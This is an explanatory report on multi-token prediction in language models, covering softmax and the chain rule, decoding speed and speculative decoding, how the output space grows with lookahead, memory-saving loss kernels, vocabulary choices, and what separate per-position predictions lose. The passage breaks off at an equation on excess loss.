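# Multi-token prediction in language models and the growth of the output space with lookahead

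## Predicting one token at a time

Multi-token prediction trains or adapts a language model to predict several future tokens from each position in a text, whereas an ordinary language model predicts only the next token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the large models that use it in training. Going through the ordinary case in some detail helps show what multi-token prediction changes and why the extra tokens are harder to handle than the first.

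### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, though some models use single bytes. Most common English words take one token each, but words in other languages tend to take more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show the twelve-word German title of an Einstein paper splitting into 27 tokens. A model's designers fix its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can output, before training starts. The vocabulary size, V, varies widely. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) used about 32,000 tokens in some experiments and the 256 possible byte values in others. Some recent models have more than 128,000 tokens.

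Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" as their running example. If each word is one token, the model looks up a list of numbers for each of the five tokens and passes these lists through a stack of layers called the trunk. Each position in the trunk can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. At the last position, "for", the trunk outputs a vector h of d numbers, called the hidden vector. This vector has to contain everything the model uses from the text to predict the next token.

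The next step is a single matrix multiplication. The unembedding matrix W has V rows and d columns, one row per vocabulary entry, and multiplying it by h gives V raw scores. These scores are the logits. The matrix is not small: with 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096 it holds about 525 million numbers. In an ordinary model W makes up the whole output head, meaning the part that turns the trunk's vector into logits for one future position. (Usage varies here. Teoh reserves "output head" for the matrix, while Gloeckle and colleagues also call the layers in front of it heads.)

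Logits can be any real numbers, so the model still has to turn them into probabilities. The softmax function does this by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin cut the vocabulary down to four words to show the arithmetic:

| Candidate | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
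| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The cross-entropy loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.5. Training changes the weights of the whole network, including both W and the trunk, in small steps that lower the average loss over a huge body of text. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one. When "all" is the true token, the gradient is −0.56 for "all" and +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08 for the others, so a training step raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three.

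A model can learn a probability distribution even though each training passage shows only one continuation. Across a large corpus, similar openings continue in different ways, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens at every step would have a perplexity of k. Teoh measured a perplexity of 10.57 for a model of 1.2 billion parameters on educational web text, which corresponds to choosing among ten or eleven equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, because the average is per token. A byte-level model can have a lower perplexity than a word-piece model and still be worse at predicting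 the same page.

### From one token to a whole text

If "all" follows, the model can run again on the longer text, and in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration it then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text continues with "all the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The general statement is the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1,x_2)\cdots p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

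where every factor also depends on the text that came before x₁.

The chain rule is an identity, so it assumes nothing about language. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes the consequences. A next-token predictor outputs probabilities for only one token at a time, but their product defines a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of future tokens. An ordinary model therefore covers the longer future without ever listing the V^n possible continuations of length n. And since any distribution over sequences factors in this way, a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could represent any of them.

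A trained model can compute the conditional probabilities of all the tokens in a finished text in one pass through its trunk, because the tokens it conditions on are already there. When it generates new text, it cannot compute p(x₂ | x₁) until x₁ has been chosen. It therefore has to pick a token, append it, and run again for the next one, so generating n tokens takes n passes. Much of the later work on multi-token prediction exploits this asymmetry.

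Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. If the model does this at every step, it generates whole texts with exactly the joint probabilities given by the chain rule. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable text. If no word after "all" had a probability above 0.5, the best pair starting with "all" would have a probability of at most 0.22. If "the" had a continuation with probability 0.9, that pair would be more probable, at 0.30, even though "the" was only the second most probable token at the first step. The shortsighted choice causes this failure and the chain rule still holds, so *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) is imprecise when it describes this as a case where the chain rule can break down.

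### Training on the true text

During training, the model predicts each token of a real passage from the true tokens before it, not from its own earlier predictions, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model favoured "the" after "So long and thanks for", it makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game of Claude Shannon's, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each miss before moving on. Because all inputs are available from the start, the trunk can process every position in parallel, and each position supplies a training signal.

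During generation, the model's input includes its own earlier outputs, with no correct tokens to replace them. A mistake at token 10 is part of the context from token 11 onwards, and the model may rarely have seen such contexts when training on real text. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias, the term used in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025).

A well-known calculation estimates how these errors compound. If a model errs with probability ε at each position, and only one answer is right, the chance of producing that answer over L tokens is about (1 − ε)^L. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 200 tokens without a mistake is roughly 13%. This estimate depends heavily on there being a single right answer, and most prose has many acceptable continuations. Bachmann and Nagarajan object that the calculation assumes training produced an accurate next-token predictor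 that makes errors only in use, and a surrounding program that detects errors and backtracks might rescue such a model. They are more worried about teacher forcing. On some tasks that require planning, the revealed part of the answer makes the later tokens so easy to predict that the model never learns how to choose the early ones. Backtracking can't fix this failure, which is one of the main arguments for giving a model training targets further ahead.

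### Why generation is slow

Each pass through the trunk uses the model's weights, and fetching them takes time when the model is large. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, far more than a processor can keep next to its arithmetic units, so the GPU has to read the weights from its main memory again for every token. NVIDIA's L4 reads 300 gigabytes per second, so one pass takes at least 47 milliseconds and a single user gets at most about 21 tokens per second, however fast the chip can multiply. The arithmetic units are mostly idle because, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), each step performs only about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights that it reads.

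When M tokens go through the same pass, a weight matrix with R rows and C columns requires 2MRC operations and 2RC bytes of weights, according to the formulas in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Only the number of operations grows with M, so a pass over several tokens takes little longer than a pass over one until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. According to the same paper, such a layer is still limited by memory at M = 32 on every GPU it considers.

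However, the M tokens have to exist before the pass begins. In a prompt they already do, which is why models process prompts much faster than they generate replies. For new text, the tokens have to be guessed first. In speculative decoding, a procedure that takes little compute drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them together in a single pass, just as it scores a finished text. The extra predictions of a multi-token model can serve as the draft.

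The time spent reading memory is a good first approximation of how long a pass takes, but it doesn't account for all of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%, so reading memory cannot account for most of the H100's time. Some of the remaining time goes to launching thousands of small operations one after another. Recording these operations once and launching them as a group made the H100 1.26 times as fast, but the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. A pass over four tokens does not need four times as many launches as a pass over one, so checking several tokens together also reduces the launch overhead per token.

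Large batches are a more serious limit. A server that handles many users at once already processes many tokens in each pass, so it has less idle computing capacity to process extra tokens with little added time. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each text in a batch has its own store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the step that reads this store remains limited by memory at any batch size.

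Mixture-of-experts models split some layers into many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Checking more tokens in these models means reading more weights, because different tokens use different experts. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) examines Mixtral, which uses two experts per token in each such layer. If routing were random, eight tokens in one pass would use more than seven distinct experts, requiring about 3.5 times the data movement of a single token. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, which reduces this a little, but the measured overhead on a mathematics task was still threefold. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) adds that the time a checking pass takes does not grow linearly with the number of drafted tokens, so one measurement is not enough to predict the others. The claim that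 checking adds almost no time applies to dense models at small batch sizes and is a poor guide elsewhere, including for DeepSeek-V3 and several other prominent mixture-of-experts models that use multi-token prediction.

### Two aims and one way of counting

Predicting several tokens is meant to speed up decoding and to train a better model. The theory behind the second goal is that a trunk which has to support predictions further ahead will learn more about how a text will continue. Gloeckle and colleagues designed their models so that a user can either discard the extra heads after training and generate as usual, or keep them to draft tokens.

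Speeding up generation and improving the model need separate evidence. Drafts save time when they match what the model would have generated next, and a mediocre model's output can be easy to match. Extra heads trained on a finished model with its weights frozen may make it much faster, but they cannot improve its next-token predictions. Conversely, extra training targets might improve the trunk even if the heads trained to predict them are too inaccurate to keep.

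In Teoh's largest comparison, at 1.2 billion parameters, adding three further tokens to the training target worsened next-token perplexity on educational web text from 10.57 to 10.89. On the same kind of text, the model trained this way generated 1.74 times as fast as ordinary decoding when it used its predictions of the extra tokens as drafts. Gloeckle and colleagues found a similar contrast, but across different models. Their best four-token model with 7 billion parameters completed natural-language prompts 2.7 times as fast with its extra heads as without. A separate model of the same size, trained on natural language with the four-token target, did somewhat worse than its next-token counterpart on six standard benchmarks.

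Papers also count lookahead differently. In this report, the lookahead n is the number of future tokens that a model predicts from one position, including the next one, so ordinary next-token prediction has n = 1. Gloeckle and colleagues count the same way. Teoh counts only the additional tokens, so a model that predicts four tokens has K = 3 in Teoh's notation and n = K + 1 = 4 here. A model with n = 4 can draft at most three tokens beyond the one that its next-token head supplies. If it drafts once per check, its accepted length, the average number of drafted tokens that pass each check, therefore cannot exceed three.

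## How the number of possible outcomes grows with lookahead

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 possible outcomes for the next token. Any token can follow any other, so the next two tokens have 32,000², or 1.02 billion, possible outcomes, and the next four have about 10¹⁸. It is easy to mistake this V^n growth for the amount of work a multi-token model does, which is far smaller. For a lookahead of four and a width of d = 4,096, as in Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the quantities that people tend to confuse are:

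| Quantity | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Possible continuations | V^n | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ |
| Logits for separate predictions | nV | 128,000 |
| Unembedding parameters, one shared matrix | Vd | 131 million |
| Unembedding parameters, one matrix per position | nVd | 524 million |
| Plausible continuations, at a perplexity of 10 | perplexity^n | about 10,000 |

### Possible, computed and plausible continuations

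The first row gives the size of the joint distribution. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct way to represent this distribution, an n-dimensional array with V entries along each side and one logit for each combination of n future tokens. This array can express every dependency between the future tokens, but its size grows exponentially with n.

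The output layer becomes too large even sooner. An ordinary output head has one row of d weights per outcome, so a head for pairs of tokens would need 1.02 billion rows of d = 4,096 weights. That is about 4.2 trillion parameters, or 600 times the size of the whole 7-billion-parameter model. A head for four-token sequences would also have too little text to train its rows. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains at most a trillion different four-token sequences, so at least 999,999 in every million rows would belong to sequences that never occur in it.

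With a tiny vocabulary, however, one can build the joint layer and test it. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings generated from a formal grammar with three characters. In one version, the output layer had a logit for each of the 3³ = 27 combinations of the next three characters. At generation time the model sampled all three characters but kept only the first, so any benefit had to come from the training target. The share of generated strings that obeyed the grammar rose for a model with 85 million parameters and fell for one with 2.4 million. The researchers suggest that the finer-grained target helps models with spare capacity and hurts those that already underfit. The experiment shows that a joint target can improve a large enough model's next-token predictions, though an artificial language with three characters is weak evidence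 about English. For real vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues call a joint layer with V^n outputs impractical and treat multi-token prediction as an approximation to it.

The usual approximation predicts each of the n positions separately, with its own softmax over V logits. The total number of logits is therefore nV, which grows linearly with n, but the model no longer represents how the future tokens depend on one another.

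The number of unembedding parameters depends on whether the positions share a matrix. They typically do, according to Teoh, which keeps the count at Vd for any lookahead. Sharing does not reduce the arithmetic, because each position still multiplies its own vector by all V rows. At two operations per weight, four positions need about 1 billion operations, compared with roughly 14 billion for a pass through 7 billion parameters. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the figure rises to 4.2 billion, about 30% of that pass. Mixture models can need even more parameters and arithmetic. *Faster Language Models with Better Multi-Token Prediction Using Tensor Decomposition* (Basharin, Chertkov and Oseledets, 2024) proposes a design in which every mixture component has a separate V-by-d matrix at every position.

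The last row of the table is a rule of thumb. A perplexity of 10 means an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 per token. By the chain rule, the losses of successive tokens add up, so the average total loss over four tokens is about 9.2, and e^9.2 is about 10,000. The four-token future is then about as uncertain as a choice among 10,000 equally likely continuations. In practice, a few continuations are very probable and there is a long tail of others. Uncertainty also varies widely between positions, since the second half of a long word may have only one sensible completion while the start of a new paragraph has thousands.

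Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024), in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, found that fewer than 0.02% of the probabilities in the trained models they examined were large enough to matter in 16-bit arithmetic. On average, the probability fell below 1 in 4,096 by about the 50th most likely token. Even a generous count of 50 options at each of four steps gives only 6.25 million continuations.

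An accurate model of the next four tokens has to distinguish thousands or perhaps millions of continuations, which is why compact representations of the joint distribution might work. But the plausible continuations change with every context, so a model can't store a fixed list of 10,000 and score only those.

### Why linear growth still strains memory

During generation, 128,000 logits take up little memory. At two bytes each they occupy 256 kilobytes, and the model needs them only at the last position of the text. Training takes more memory because teacher forcing produces a prediction at every position of every passage in the batch.

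*Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai et al., 2024) gives the example of Gemma, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000. A batch of 8 passages with 4,096 tokens each has 32,768 positions, and the next-token logits alone occupy 16.8 gigabytes. Four heads would produce 67 gigabytes of logits, and their gradients would take another 67. The GPUs in the paper's tests have 80 gigabytes of memory. The trunk's output vectors for the same batch would need less than 0.3 gigabytes at a width of 4,096, because the width d is so much smaller than the vocabulary size V.

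Even with a lookahead of one, the output layer can use more memory than everything else in training combined. Wijmans and colleagues calculated that, on a 16-GPU setup, the stored log-probabilities take 40% of the memory for Phi 3.5 Mini (V = 32,064), 65% for Llama 3 8B (V = 128,000) and 89% for Gemma 2 2B (V = 256,128). Model size also affects these shares. Gemma 2 2B is much smaller than Llama 3 8B, so the rest of its training needs less memory.

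Gloeckle and colleagues dealt with this by changing the order of the computation. The obvious program runs the trunk, runs all n heads, adds up their losses and then works backwards through the network to find the gradients. All n sets of logits then have to be in memory at once. Their program runs the trunk and then completes one head at a time:

1. Run the first head forward from the trunk's output and compute its logits and loss.
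2. Work backwards through that head to get the gradient of its loss with respect to the trunk's output.
3. Add this gradient to a running total, which has only d numbers per position, and delete the logits.
4. Repeat for the remaining heads, then send the total backwards through the trunk once.

The result is the same as before, because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. Peak memory per position falls from O(nV + d) to O(V + d). With V = 32,000, d = 4,096 and four heads, it falls from about 132,000 numbers to 36,000, not counting the logit gradients.

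In Gloeckle and colleagues' timings, training with n = 2 took 2% to 7% longer than next-token training, and training with n = 4 took 7% to 22% longer, although they write that separate backward passes add no runtime. The smallest model, with 0.3 billion parameters, had the largest overhead, and the 13-billion-parameter model took 9% longer at n = 4. They attribute the delay to how their program spreads the weights over many GPUs. Separate backward passes prevented it from transferring one layer's weights while computing another, and they expect a better implementation to remove the delay.

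### Computing the loss without storing the logits

Running the heads in sequence still leaves one full set of logits in memory. A fused cross-entropy kernel removes that too. A kernel is a program that a GPU runs as a single operation, and this one combines the multiplication by the unembedding matrix with the calculation of the loss. It relies on the fact that the loss at a position depends on only two numbers, the logit of the true token and the logarithm of a sum over the vocabulary:

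$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{u_j} - u_{\text{true}}$$

The kernel can build up the sum while it works through the vocabulary, discarding each logit after use. Since e to the power of a large logit can overflow, it keeps two running values per position, as *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) describes: the largest logit so far, m, and the sum s of the exponentials relative to m. For each new logit u, the update is

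$$m' = \max(m, u), \qquad s' = s\,e^{m-m'} + e^{u-m'}$$

and at the end the logarithm of the full sum is m + ln s. The four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin shows that nothing is lost. Suppose the kernel starts with "that" (−0.5) and "your" (0.1). It then has m = 0.1 and s = 1.55. After "the" (0.9) and "all" (1.2) it has m = 1.2 and s = 2.26, so the logarithm of the sum is 2.01. Subtracting the logit of "all" gives a loss of 0.81, the same as the full softmax gives apart from rounding.

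To compute the gradients, the kernel needs each token's probability, which is e raised to the difference between the token's logit and the logarithm of the sum. By then it has discarded the logits, so it recomputes them block by block. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic.

Wijmans and colleagues measured the effect on a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2 2B. Memory for computing the loss fell from 24 gigabytes to 1 megabyte. Memory for the loss and gradients together fell from 28 gigabytes to about 1.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the gradients, which any method has to output. The kernel took 145 milliseconds, compared with 208 for the standard PyTorch code and 143 for a compiled version of it.

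However, the kernel reaches that speed by skipping blocks of the vocabulary in which every probability is too small to affect the gradient in 16-bit arithmetic; without skipping them, it took 357 milliseconds. Skipping blocks did no harm in fine-tuning, but it worsened perplexity in pretraining because tokens that rarely appear in the training data received no gradient. For pretraining, Wijmans and colleagues recommend a version that skips no blocks when computing the gradient for the unembedding matrix and that adds numbers more precisely. This version used 2.3 gigabytes and took 313 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the compiled code for this one step. The freed memory allows larger batches, which can make up for the lost time. With Mistral NeMo, doubling the batch size cut total training time by 16%.

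Hsu and colleagues divide the work by position instead. Their kernel takes a group of positions, computes all V logits for each, overwrites the logits with their gradients and moves on to the next group. They tested it on multi-token training with Medusa, which attaches extra prediction heads to a finished model. The model was Llama 3 8B, with three and five extra heads (n = 4 and n = 6). Without the kernel, these runs were very likely to exceed the available memory. They measured only memory use and training throughput, and did not try to train heads good enough to speed up generation.

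Fused kernels are now common in pretraining, according to Teoh, and they make the order in which the heads run much less important for memory. But standard fused kernels can't handle the direct method of training a head to match the model's own next-token distribution instead of just the true token, because that method compares two full sets of V probabilities at each position. Teoh found a way to get the same gradient for the heads and trunk from the ordinary cross-entropy losses, without storing the logits.

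### Bytes or word pieces

Since both the logits and the unembedding matrix scale with V, one option is to shrink V to the 256 possible bytes. To cover the same text, a byte-level model needs a longer window, so comparing a four-byte window with a four-token window would be misleading. In Gloeckle and colleagues' code data, 314 billion bytes correspond to about 116 billion tokens, or 2.7 bytes per token. Four word pieces therefore cover about as much text as eleven bytes:

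| | Four word pieces | Eleven bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible continuations | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Logits | 128,000 | 2,816 |
| Shared unembedding matrix (d = 4,096) | 131 million | 1.0 million |
| Separate unembedding matrices | 524 million | 11.5 million |

The byte model needs 45 times fewer logits even though its number of possible continuations is 300 million times larger. Most of the additional byte strings are gibberish. The number of plausible continuations hardly changes, because it depends on the text, not on how a tokenizer divides it. If the perplexity per word piece is 10, the equivalent perplexity per byte is 10^(1/2.7), or about 2.3, and both give roughly 10,000 plausible continuations over the full window.

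Gloeckle and colleagues call separate unembedding matrices prohibitive for large-scale training, but they could use them in their own byte-level models because a byte has only 256 possible values. Even 32 separate matrices then have only about 34 million parameters in total, which is negligible in a model of 7 billion. Their usual design gives each extra head a transformer layer and removes that layer from the trunk, so 32 heads would have used nearly all of the model's 32 layers. Grivas and colleagues also learn a separate matrix for each position, with windows of up to 16 bytes.

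Small vocabularies reduce the number of logits but create two other problems. The trunk has to process 2.7 times as many positions for the same code, and a longer window contains more dependencies that separate predictions miss. The second problem is worse than one would expect from the small number of logits, because bytes within a word constrain each other very strongly.

### Putting whole phrases in the vocabulary

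A larger vocabulary does the opposite by letting one token cover more text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until it is full. Normally the tokenizer first splits the text at spaces, so no token can span more than one word. The tokenizer in *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) learns ordinary word pieces up to a chosen vocabulary size and then continues merging across spaces, so a phrase such as "by the way" can become a single token.

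Adding common combinations of word pieces to the vocabulary gives those few outcomes in the joint distribution their own logits. The model can then predict such a phrase in one ordinary step, with no extra heads and nothing to check afterwards. The version that scored best on benchmarks learned 180,000 word pieces first and used the remaining 20,000 entries for a second stage, which added the combinations. Since 180,000 word pieces can form 32 billion pairs, the fixed list covers only a tiny part of the possible combinations, but these are the most frequent ones.

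With 200,000 vocabulary entries, ordinary BPE averaged 4.45 bytes per token on a held-out sample, and the most compact SuperBPE tokenizer averaged 6.63. Ordinary BPE cannot go much higher, because even if every word in the sample had its own token, the average would be 4.68 bytes, the average length of a word. SuperBPE passed that limit with about 12,000 entries.

Liu and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters with the same compute budget. The best SuperBPE model averaged 43.8 on 30 tasks, compared with 39.8 for the BPE model, and needed 27% less compute to generate or process a given text. The gain in accuracy was uneven. Scores rose by nearly 10 points on average on the 12 multiple-choice tasks, but the average change was about a quarter of a point on the 18 others, where the model has to write out an answer. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage,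 the score fell from 77.0 to 70.6. The savings in compute are therefore better established than a general improvement in quality.

Huang and colleagues separate a model's input vocabulary from its output vocabulary. Reading a token means looking up one row in a table, so the computation barely depends on the table's size, whereas predicting a token requires scoring every row. They therefore added entries for two- and three-token combinations on the input side only, with 12.8 million rows in total. Three-token combinations alone would need about 10¹⁵ rows, so they assigned combinations to rows by taking the remainder of an index number, which makes many combinations share a row. A model with 400 million parameters, not counting the billions in this table, reached the training loss of an ordinary model with 1 billion. Sharing rows works for input because the model only needs a useful description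 of the text so far. At the output, two continuations that shared a row would get the same logit, and the model could not choose between them.

Gloeckle and colleagues say in their conclusion that the best vocabulary size for multi-token prediction probably differs from the best size for next-token prediction. This is plausible because larger tokens shorten the sequence, while multi-token prediction changes how much computation the model spends on each byte. Judging by their results, the length of text predicted may matter more than the number of tokens. Of the byte windows they tried (1, 8, 16 and 32), 8 bytes worked best, and with word pieces the best lookahead was usually four tokens, or about 11 bytes. But their byte and word-piece models had different heads and were trained on different amounts of data, and the byte windows were far apart.

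Huang and colleagues found that a larger input vocabulary and multi-token prediction each improved their model, and that combining them improved it further. This supports tuning the input vocabulary alongside the training target, but it does not show which output vocabulary is best for a given lookahead. Answering that would require training models with different combinations of output vocabulary and lookahead, and comparing them over equal lengths of text.

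### Trimming the vocabulary for drafts

In speculative decoding, the drafter can have a smaller vocabulary than the full model. A drafter that scores 128,256 tokens at a width of 4,096 and drafts one token at a time has to read an unembedding matrix of about 1 gigabyte for each token. On an L4 GPU, each read takes 3.5 milliseconds, so the reads for a three-token draft take over 10 milliseconds, compared with about 47 for a full pass through a 7-billion-parameter model.

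*FR-Spec* (2025) reduces the computation in the drafter's output layer by drafting only frequent tokens. As *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes, the method counts how often each token occurs in a dataset and copies the output-layer rows for the m most frequent tokens into a smaller matrix. The drafter needs no retraining. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which uses the method in models for phones and other small devices, reports that it cuts this computation by up to 75%. A 75% cut corresponds to keeping a quarter of the rows.

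The full model still checks every draft with its complete vocabulary, so the final output follows the same distribution as before. But the drafter can never propose a token that is missing from its list. When the full model picks such a token, it rejects the draft at that point and supplies the token itself. Trimming the list speeds up decoding if the time saved on common tokens exceeds the time lost to these shorter drafts. In the tests in *FR-Spec*, trimming made decoding 1.12 times as fast as with EAGLE-2, a method that drafts with a small network, and 1.08 times as fast as with Medusa. *FR-Spec* acknowledges that using the same list for every text is a limitation. A list based on general English is likely to do worse on chemical names or on a language that was rare in the dataset.

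### Letting the window vary

All these designs use the same lookahead at every position, although some stretches of text are much easier to predict than others. In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026) vary the lookahead with the structure of the text. They start from a byte-level model that groups bytes into segments. At each byte, a small boundary predictor estimates whether a segment should end there. The model averages the vectors in each segment into one, runs its main stack of layers on this shorter sequence and then copies the results back to the byte positions. They train the boundary predictor together with the rest of the model, and an extra loss term keeps the average segment between 3 and 3.8 bytes long, though individual segments can be shorter or longer.

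An ordinary next-byte head predicts the first byte of a segment, and a single multi-byte head predicts all the others at once. The multi-byte head is a pair of transformer layers that handles any number of positions, because segments vary in length and a fixed set of heads for the second, third and fourth bytes would not fit them all. Each position in the segment starts from a copy of the same vector, which describes the text up to the end of the previous segment. An attention mask restricts each position to information from the previous segment and from earlier positions in its own. Since those earlier positions hold only copies, the true bytes of the segment cannot leak into the predictions. The head has the same number of parameters however many bytes it predicts.

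During generation, the user sets how many candidate bytes the head produces, and can increase this number without retraining by making more copies of the last vector. The model keeps candidates from left to right as long as each has a probability above a threshold, normally 0.9, and discards the rest. The number of bytes added in a step therefore depends on the model's confidence. In a sample of 100 steps, each with six candidates besides the byte from the next-byte head, the model kept between zero and six candidates, with a mean of 3.05. It kept all six in 15% of steps.

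With this threshold, the output can differ from what the next-byte head would have produced. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised throughput by about 10% and reduced the average score on three summarization and translation tasks by about 3 points. Owodunni and colleagues also tested speculative decoding, in which the next-byte head checks the candidates, and found that scores stayed constant as the number of candidates increased. All these results come from models with 373 million parameters trained on 50 billion bytes of English, so it is unclear how well the learned segments would work at larger scales.

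The variable window changes how many bytes the model predicts at once, but the model still predicts each byte separately. Six candidate bytes require 6 × 256 = 1,536 logits, and each chosen byte can influence only the predictions made in later passes.

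## What separate predictions for each position leave out

A model that predicts each future position separately can be right about every position and still produce sequences that never occur. Suppose the next two words of a text must be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability, and each word is one token. The head for the first position gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and the head for the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Both heads are right, but if the model samples the two positions independently, half of its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its measurements of how much such predictions lose.

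### Correct marginals, wrong combinations

Two future tokens are conditionally independent, given the text so far, if knowing one would not change the probabilities of the other. In the example they are fully dependent, because "New" makes "York" certain.

The second head cannot use this fact because it never receives the first token as an input. During training it sees similar openings followed by different first tokens, and its loss is lowest when it averages over them:

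$$p(x_2) = \sum_{x_1} p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

This average is the marginal distribution of the second token. A model with n separate heads therefore learns n marginals. Multiplying them does give a joint distribution, but it is the one in which all the tokens are conditionally independent:

| Continuation | True probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
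| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

The problem gets worse quickly as the lookahead grows. If two equally likely continuations differ at all n positions, independent sampling produces each with probability 2^(−n), so it produces a valid one with probability 2^(1−n). That is one half for two tokens, one eighth for four and 1 in 128 for eight. With m such continuations the probability is m^(1−n), so with ten continuations of four tokens, about one sample in a thousand is valid. Real continuations often share tokens, and one is often much more likely than the rest, both of which raise the probability of a valid sample. For example, if two continuations differ at all four positions but one has a probability of 0.9, independent sampling produces a valid one about 66% of the time.

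Grivas and colleagues give an example with bytes. A model asked to name a capital of South Africa might assign equal probability to "Cape Town" and "Pretoria". If it predicts each byte in an eight-byte window separately, it could answer "Cretoria" or even "Crptoria". The first eight bytes of the two names differ at every position, so the model gives all 256 combinations the same probability, although only two of them are correct.

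Song and Zhou (2025), in *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms*, use the example of poker hands with two-word names. If "high card", "two pair", "full house" and "straight flush" are equally likely, sampling each word independently can produce "high house", and 12 of the 16 possible combinations are not poker hands. They argue that researchers should check whether a generation procedure can represent the right distribution before choosing a training method, because no training method can make independent sampling reproduce the dependencies between words. Their criticism applies to using the heads' outputs directly. Developers can avoid the problem by discarding the extra heads after training, having the full model check their drafts, or using a design that restores the dependencies.

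### Total correlation

The size of the loss has an exact measure, which is based on entropy. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log₂ p over its outcomes, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy is also the lowest average loss that any model can reach, if the loss uses base-2 logarithms. (One bit is about 0.69 in the natural logarithms that training normally uses.)

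The total correlation of the next n tokens is the sum of their marginal entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

with every entropy conditioned on the text so far. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that an independent model's average loss must exceed the best possible loss by at least this amount. They were studying translation models that output a whole sentence at once, but the proof applies to any set of separate predictions:

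1. The model's loss over the window is the sum of its losses at the n positions.
2. The average loss at position i is at least H(X_i), and it equals H(X_i) only if the prediction is the exact marginal.
3. A model of the joint distribution can reach an average loss of H(X₁, …, X_n).
4. The smallest possible excess is therefore the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy, which is C.

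If a window of n tokens has two equally likely continuations that differ at every position, each position has an entropy of 1 bit. The whole continuation also has an entropy of 1 bit, because the first token determines the rest, so the total correlation is n − 1 bits. Asadov and colleagues show that this is the maximum for n two-way choices with equal odds. More generally, total correlation is at most the sum of the marginal entropies minus the largest of them, so separate predictions lose nothing when only one position in the window is uncertain.

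The marginals set this upper limit, but they don't determine the actual value. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins of which exactly two always land heads. In both cases each coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, but the total correlation is 0 in the first and 1.415 bits in the second.

Real heads also make mistakes about the marginals. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the full excess loss into two parts:

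$$\text{excess loss} = C + \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

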